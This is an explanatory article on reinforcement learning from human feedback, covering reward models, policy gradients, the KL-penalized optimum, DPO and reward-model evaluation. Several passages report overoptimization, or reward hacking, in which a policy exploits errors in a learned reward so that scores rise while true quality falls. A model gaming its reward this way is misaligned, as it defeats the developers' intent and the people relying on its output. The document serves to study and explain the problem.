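# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with policy-gradient optimization

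## The training loop and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system toward a goal that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the system to increase the predicted approval. The method first worked at scale on video games and simulated robots. It is now best known for turning large language models from text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

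A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Sampling one token after another produces an answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under weights $\theta$.

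### Demonstrations, then comparisons

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, not to answer requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in correcting this. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict those answers token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that made the full method widely known.

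Training a model by imitation has limits. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the imitation loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it rewards the model for copying weak demonstrations as well as strong ones. Good demonstrations are also expensive, and qualities like tone have no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

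Hence a second dataset, of preference pairs. Each entry holds a prompt, the answer a person preferred ($y_w$) and the answer that person rejected ($y_l$). Choices are not scores, and the loop needs scores. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, which posits a hidden score $r(x,y)$ for every answer and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

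Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To build the reward model, engineers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues note that if the network's features stayed fixed, this would be logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

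The formula uses only score differences, so the data don't determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the data also don't determine whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another, which will matter for baselines.

The formula also assumes that the chance of human error approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but people make mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Human labels are noisy in general. The InstructGPT labelers, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

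### One prompt through the loop

Reinforcement learning can start once the SFT model and the reward model are trained. In the example below, the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue that a six-year-old would understand. The penalty coefficient comes from InstructGPT, and the other numbers are invented.

1. The policy samples an answer (a rollout). The log-probability of the whole answer under the policy is −40.
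2. The reward model takes in the prompt and the finished answer and returns a score of 1.5.
3. The reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, assigns the same tokens a log-probability of −45. The policy therefore favours this answer more than the reference does, by 5 units. Multiplying by the coefficient $\beta = 0.02$ gives a penalty of 0.1.
4. The net reward is 1.4. If that is better than expected for this prompt, the optimizer changes the policy's weights to make the answer more likely, and if it is worse, less likely.

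Steps 2 and 3 together compute

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The average of the bracketed difference over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is why the penalty is called a KL penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. It also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers. The optimal policy under this penalized objective has a closed form, but no one can compute it directly for a real language model.

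A real run does this in batches. InstructGPT's run used 256,000 answers in 500 batches of 512. It drew on about 31,000 prompts, so each came up roughly eight times. Nobody labels answers during the run because the reward model has already been trained on human judgments. People are needed again only if the developers pause to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

Up to four networks sit in memory:

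| Network | Job | Weights during this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Samples answers | Trained |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Frozen |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen |
| Critic | Predicts the final reward from a partial answer | Trained |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a critic, but simpler algorithms do not. The networks can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and critic of 6 billion parameters each, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model tended to be unstable.

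The equations for PPO include another policy, the "old" policy, which newcomers often confuse with the reference model. Lambert separates the two in *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF. The old policy is the version that sampled the current batch, so it changes with every batch, while the reference model never changes. The old policy usually takes no extra memory for weights, because the software only needs the log-probabilities it recorded during sampling.

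### Where the gradient comes from

Neural networks learn by differentiating a loss with respect to the weights. In step 4, however, the reward is computed from randomly sampled discrete tokens, and gradients cannot be backpropagated through the sampling. The log-derivative trick avoids this problem.

For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the expected reward, a sum over every possible answer:

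$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y), \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y).$$

There are far too many answers to list, and sampling cannot estimate the second sum as it stands, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution. But the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, and so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting,

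$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The probability has moved into the sampling. Likely answers turn up more often in the batch, and a plain average over the batch estimates the gradient. (The penalty inside $R$ does depend on $\theta$, but the extra term this creates is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which the next derivation shows to be zero.)

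The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Any deep-learning library can compute this. The code in Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, comes down to three lines: add up the token log-probabilities, multiply by the reward signal with a minus sign, and backpropagate.

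Supervised fine-tuning follows the same gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, but uses human-written answers and gives each a weight of 1. The policy gradient uses the model's own answers and weights them by reward, and the weight can be negative. The update doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a neural network, a test suite or a person.

### Why a baseline costs nothing

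The gradient estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable parameter and gives one of two answers, A or B, each with probability one half. A earns a reward of 10 and B a reward of 11. With a logistic parameterization, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is +0.5 when the policy samples B and −0.5 when it samples A, so the update is +5.5 for B and −5.0 for A. The average, +0.25, correctly favours B, but it is small compared with either update, and the sign of each update depends only on which answer was sampled.

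If we subtract 10.5 from both rewards, sampling B gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = +0.25$, and sampling A gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = +0.25$. The average is the same as before, but the noise is gone because both samples give the same value.

Real problems are never this tidy, but the average always survives. For any number $b(x)$ that does not depend on the sampled answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

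Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so pushing every answer up by the same amount has no net effect. The baseline is $b(x)$, and $R(x,y) - b(x)$ estimates the advantage, which is how much better the answer did than expected.

The proof holds for any baseline, so it gives no basis for choosing one. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledged this and reported only a general belief that comparing each reward with an estimate from past experience works better. For language models, the usual baselines are an average over the batch, a running average, the mean reward of other answers to the same prompt, and a critic's prediction. The last two have an advantage with preference rewards because they adapt to the prompt. Bradley–Terry data don't determine the zero point of each prompt's scores, and a baseline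 that adapts to the prompt can cancel that arbitrary offset, while a batch-wide average leaves it in as noise.

### One action or many

So far the whole answer has counted as a single action with a single reward. In reinforcement learning, this is a contextual bandit problem, in which the policy is given a situation, acts once, and receives a reward, and the episode ends. The alternative is to count each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the environment only appends the latest token.

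If every token in an answer carries the same weight, $R(x,y) - b(x)$, the two views produce the same gradient, because the log-probability of the answer is already a sum over tokens. They separate once tokens get different weights, which can happen in two ways. The KL penalty splits naturally into a charge per token, and a token cannot affect charges that came before it, so the token view drops those from its weight:

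$$G_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{k \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The baseline can also depend on the partial answer. If a critic predicts a high score halfway through an answer and a low one a sentence later, the drop counts against that sentence. Treating the whole answer as a single action instead gives every token equal credit or blame, whether it helped or hurt. PPO with a critic assigns credit token by token, while methods that compare a group of answers to one prompt generally assign it to the whole answer.

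In practice people mix the two framings. Ouyang and colleagues describe their setting as a bandit, yet they apply the KL penalty to each token and train a critic. It seems fairer to treat the choice of framing as a way to organize the calculation than as a claim about what kind of problem language generation is.

Reinforcement learning normally also discounts, multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. RLHF almost always sets $\gamma = 1$, because the reward model judges the finished text and the opening matters no less to a reader when more tokens follow it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 500-token answer, the first token would receive under 1% of the final score. Lambert's textbook suggests that discounting may matter again for agents that call tools and browse the web, where the steps are separate decisions.

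### From REINFORCE to InstructGPT

The update rule is much older than the language models. Williams called it REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In modern terms, these factors are the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. He also gave a version for episodes with one reward at the end, which applies to a language model whose answer gets a single score.

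Williams took the reward as given, but Christiano and colleagues learned it from people, who watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent and picked the better one. With feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, the agent learned Atari games and simulated locomotion without access to the true reward function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time. Collecting comparisons throughout training also kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

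In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. When the model was tuned on 5,000 comparisons of the style of story continuations, people preferred it to the original 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. Models tuned on 60,000 comparisons learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which labelers rewarded, possibly because copying made accuracy quick to check.

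Stiennon and colleagues responded by using larger models and supervising labelers more closely. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Some of the gain came from the length of the summaries, and controlling for length lowered the preference rate for their feedback-trained models by about five points.

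InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the full range of prompts customers submitted. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but that figure also includes the effect of training on demonstrations. Against a supervised model of the same size, the win rate was about 73%, which is a better measure of what the reward model and reinforcement learning added. The training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in pretraining updates. Labelers who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences, which is some evidence that the policy had not just learned the preferences of the labelers who trained it.

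Those models are long obsolete, but the loop is still in use. In 2026, Liu and colleagues described it as the standard framework for aligning language models with human preferences. They treat training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, as an extension of it. According to Lambert's lecture, verifiable rewards play the larger part in building the most capable models, while the learned reward model handles subjective qualities that a program cannot check. The lecture describes both as using the same policy-gradient algorithms, though training on verifiable rewards often uses a weaker KL penalty or none.

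## The objective and what its solution looks like

Averaging the penalized reward over the policy's own answers gives the quantity that RLHF tries to maximize. For a single prompt $x$ it is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

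and the full objective averages this over prompts. A neural network can only approach the maximum. But if the policy could be any probability distribution over answers, the maximum would have an exact formula, and most of the theory of RLHF starts from it.

### Deriving the optimum

Leave out the prompt to shorten the notation, and put both terms under one sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

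The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing by its total, $Z$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ back in gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. The proof follows *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), though the result is much older.

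Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$, so it doesn't matter here that Bradley–Terry data determine each prompt's scores only up to a constant. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the spread of the reward model's scores. The last equation also shows that the objective for a policy $\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ below its maximum. If a network cannot represent $\pi^*$, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

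Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, $0.3 \times e = 0.815$ and $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.739$. Their sum is $Z = 2.154$, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives the second row below.

| | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
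| $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | <0.01 | <0.01 | >0.99 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms.) Each further gain in reward costs more divergence than the one before.

With three answers, $Z$ is quick to compute, but for a language model the computation is infeasible. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), so there are more than $10^{510}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. Policy gradients can move the model toward $\pi^*$ without computing $Z$.

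### The optimum as a posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which fits a more tractable distribution to a posterior that no one can compute.

On this reading, the penalty does more than guard against a flawed reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A model that always gives its single best answer lacks variety, and its probabilities are no longer useful as a measure of uncertainty.

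This interpretation also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A developer can approximate the same posterior without changing the weights, by sampling answers at generation time and discarding some of them. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on the equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

The value of the Bayesian vocabulary is debatable. The data don't determine $\beta$, which sets how strongly the evidence counts, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing it. The Bayesian view also doesn't explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments that Anthropic researchers reported in 2022. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from economic models of choice, in which a person maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default.

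### Picking the best of n

The simplest way to get higher-scoring answers without any training is to sample $n$ answers from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. This procedure defines a new distribution over answers, whose KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula.

Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer, and assume there are no ties. For an answer to win, the other $n-1$ must all score lower, so best-of-$n$ multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Among winners, $u$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. Therefore

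$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With ties, the formula is an upper bound. The divergence is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and only 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$, so best-of-$n$ stays near the reference model, but it requires generating $n$ samples per prompt.

In the three-answer example, best-of-4 gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, with a mean reward of 1.21 and a divergence of 0.52 nats. The penalized optimum with the same divergence has a mean reward of about 1.26. No distribution can have a higher mean reward than $\pi^*$ at the same divergence, but best-of-$n$ comes close.

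That comparison takes the reward as given, but if the reward is wrong, even the exact optimum can get worse as the penalty weakens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs and a proxy reward that favours two rare, poor ones. The base distribution has a true mean reward of about 0.31. As optimization against the proxy gets stronger, true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. This is overoptimization, in which the proxy's score keeps rising after true quality stops improving. The calculation involves no network or sampling noise, so only the error in the proxy can explain the decline.

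### Turning the formula around

The formula for the optimum also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example at $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Consecutive values differ by 1, as the rewards do, and adding $\log Z = 0.77$ to each recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

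The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and $\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that anyone can compute from a preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

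This is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling, because the policy's own log-ratio serves as the reward.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the implicit reward is right for every possible answer. The derivation led many people to describe the two as equivalent, but supervised learning offers only a small average error on answers like those in the dataset.

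### What the data must cover

Whether a small average error is good enough depends on coverage, which is how well the answers in the dataset represent the answers a policy might give. Song and colleagues take the dataset's answers to come from the reference model and compare two conditions:

- Global coverage requires $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \le C$ for every answer and every possible policy.
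- Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

They prove that DPO needs the global condition. Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model only gives the first two. Suppose DPO slightly underestimates the rewards of both. Its policy then gives them slightly too little probability, and the remainder goes to the third answer. No training pair contains that answer, so the loss does not penalize the mistake. But the reference model gives the third answer zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective $-\infty$.

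Online training samples from the current policy, so it would eventually sample the third answer and penalize it. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the optimal policy's divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, and local coverage is enough. The shortfall for both methods is at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward and $C$ is the coverage constant, but $C$ is smaller for the online method because it needs only local coverage.

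The theorem ranks the methods but can't be used to predict how well either will perform. A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the zero in the counterexample never occurs exactly, but the constants are still enormous. If the reference model gives some answer a log-probability of −45, the global $C$ is at least $e^{45}$, or about $3 \times 10^{19}$. The online bound is also loose, since scores between −5 and 5 and InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 would allow a divergence of 500 nats. The proof also assumes that online training finds the exact optimum, which PPO does not do.

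One experiment does support the mechanism. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarization task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, divergence from the reference fell from 45 to 27 nats, and the win rate rose by about four points.

### How many comparisons it takes

Other theorems concern how quickly the policy approaches the optimum as people supply more preference labels. The usual measure is regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over all rounds of training. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes XPO, an online version of DPO that collects labels on new answers as it trains and adds a term that encourages exploration. After $T$ labels, XPO's shortfall is on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. Bose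 and colleagues prove that adding an existing set of comparisons can reduce the number of new ones needed.

These bounds assume Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded rewards and an exact solution to the optimization problem in every round. Most importantly, they assume new labels on the policy's latest answers. The standard loop freezes the reward model and collects no such labels, so longer training can bring the policy closer to the optimum for the learned reward but cannot correct that reward.

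The penalty does limit the harm from small reward errors, since a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum $\pi^*$ by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, if the reward model scores C at 2.2 when the true value is 2, optimizing the wrong score lowers the true objective by about 0.005. At 2.4 the loss is 0.019, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Statistical error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons, and its square shrinks as $1/n$, so with good coverage and a fixed $\beta$, the loss can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. However, the loss from a given small error grows roughly as $1/\beta$, and developers often want $\beta$ small.

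### When rare errors are very large

A reward model with a low average error can still make a few very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that, in this case, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

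Suppose the reference model produces an answer scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that produces an answer scoring above one million once in 100,000 tries gains at least 10 in mean reward. Its divergence from the reference is about $10^{-5} \log(10^{-5}/10^{-12})$, or 0.00016 nats. The other 99,999 answers are the same as before, so true quality barely changes. If the probability of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

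The closed form also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because $Z$ is then infinite for every $\beta$ and no optimum exists.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found little sign of this problem. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model scores that were approximately normally distributed. The team also searched for token sequences that would earn extreme rewards. Inserting the best sequence into 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the mean reward by only about 0.02. Both reward models are small and old by current standards. A developer can also rule out the heavy-tailed case by bounding the reward, since no answer can then score above the bound.

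Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, true quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, but their proof assumes that the errors are independent of quality and that quality is unbounded. They say the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards. A program that checks answers gives a bounded reward but can still be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes such checkers, therefore distinguishes a penalty's control over distance from the reference model from any guarantee of correctness.

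### Why the optimum can lack variety

Users often notice that trained models give similar answers again and again. The obvious suspects are poor exploration and unstable optimization. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, argue that the objective itself is often responsible. For any two answers, $Z$ cancels and the closed form gives

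$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$ makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely. Perfect optimization would therefore in effect produce a single answer.

For preference rewards, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the reference odds between two answers by the odds that a person prefers one to the other. Smaller values of $\beta$ raise those preference odds to the power $1/\beta$. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward gap of 1, which reflects only a mild preference, multiplies the reference odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A finite run can stop well short of the optimum, and then the length of training limits drift from the reference model as much as $\beta$ does.

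Verifiable rewards often lead to exact ties, because every correct answer earns 1. The reward term then cancels in the odds between two correct answers, so those odds stay the same as under the reference policy at any $\beta$, even if one answer was much rarer than the other.

Between these cases, the most likely answer depends on $\beta$. In the three-answer example, B and C are equally likely at $\beta = 1/\log 3 \approx 0.91$. Above that value, B is more likely because the reference model gives it a higher probability than C, and below it, C is more likely.

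The optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce, so it is never strictly deterministic. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this correct premise in a proof that appears to contradict the points above. But sampling will almost never produce an answer with probability $10^{-43}$, so such an answer is not a useful alternative in practice.

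The harder disagreement is about the direction of the KL divergence. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) study models trained to reason and attribute the models' loss of diversity to the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which penalizes a policy for giving answers the target rarely gives but hardly penalizes it for omitting answers the target often gives. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough policy can match its target under either direction, so diversity depends on the shape of the target. They also show that replacing the penalty with the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, gives a different family of optima that can be just as concentrated.

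Dymetman offers a way to reconcile the two explanations. With a pass-or-fail reward, the exact optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct answers as $\beta$ goes to zero, and that distribution can be quite varied. A real network may be unable to represent it, in which case the best policy available is a different one. In Dymetman's example, one candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers much as the reference model does. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, the repetitive policy scores higher. On this account, both explanations can be right, because diversity depends on the target's shape when the policy can match the target and on the direction of the divergence when it cannot.

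*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty only opposes, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. GX-Chen and colleagues instead set a reward threshold for good answers and use the good answer that is most likely under the reference model as an anchor. They then reset the rewards of the other good answers so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With a threshold of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$ in the three-answer example, C's reward drops from 2 to 1.55 and the optimum becomes 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. The method needs no separate measure of diversity, but it relies on the reward to identify good answers. With a learned reward model, a rare answer that scores above the threshold by mistake gets the same boost as a rare good answer.

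## Training the reward model and keeping it current

The formula for the optimum takes the reward as given. In practice, a team has to build the reward model, decide whether it is good enough to train against, and correct it as the policy changes.

### Fitting a scalar model

A scalar reward model, the kind fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, gives each answer a single number. It usually starts as an instruction-tuned language model, with the output layer replaced by a small linear one. The new layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the end of the answer, so scoring takes one pass over the prompt and answer.

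A reward model's quality depends heavily on its starting model and training data. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several open language models, using two public preference datasets. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. One dataset helped more with safety and the other with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average score for every starting model. Teams have traditionally trained reward models for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best models in this experiment were trained for two.

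### What a benchmark can predict

Reward models are usually tested by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often they score the preferred answer higher. RewardBench 2 makes the test harder by pairing each good answer with three bad ones in most of its six domains, so random guessing would score 25%. One domain uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones. The best model in the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from Skywork, scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on prompts with precise constraints, such as avoiding the letter u.

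This kind of accuracy predicts best-of-$n$ results well. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to select among 16 answers per prompt, and the models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on the downstream tasks.

A reward model's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well PPO will work with it. In one study, researchers ran PPO on the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Decent reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, led to about the same result, close to what DPO achieved on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models led to much worse results. These had been trained from a different starting model than the policy, or on different prompts than PPO used.

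Best-of-$n$ only chooses among answers that the starting model already gives, while PPO keeps moving the policy toward whatever scores well. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed similarly in best-of-$n$, but two of them soon led to overoptimization, also called reward hacking, under PPO.

### Accurate rankings can still teach slowly

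Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model must also give clearly different scores to the policy's own answers to a prompt. They measure this with reward variance, the variance of those scores.

The reason is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable logit per answer and no KL penalty. The gradient for answer $y$ is $\pi(y)(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. Since $\pi(y)^2 \le \pi(y)$,

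$$\|\nabla J\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y) - \bar r)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y) (r(y) - \bar r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r).$$

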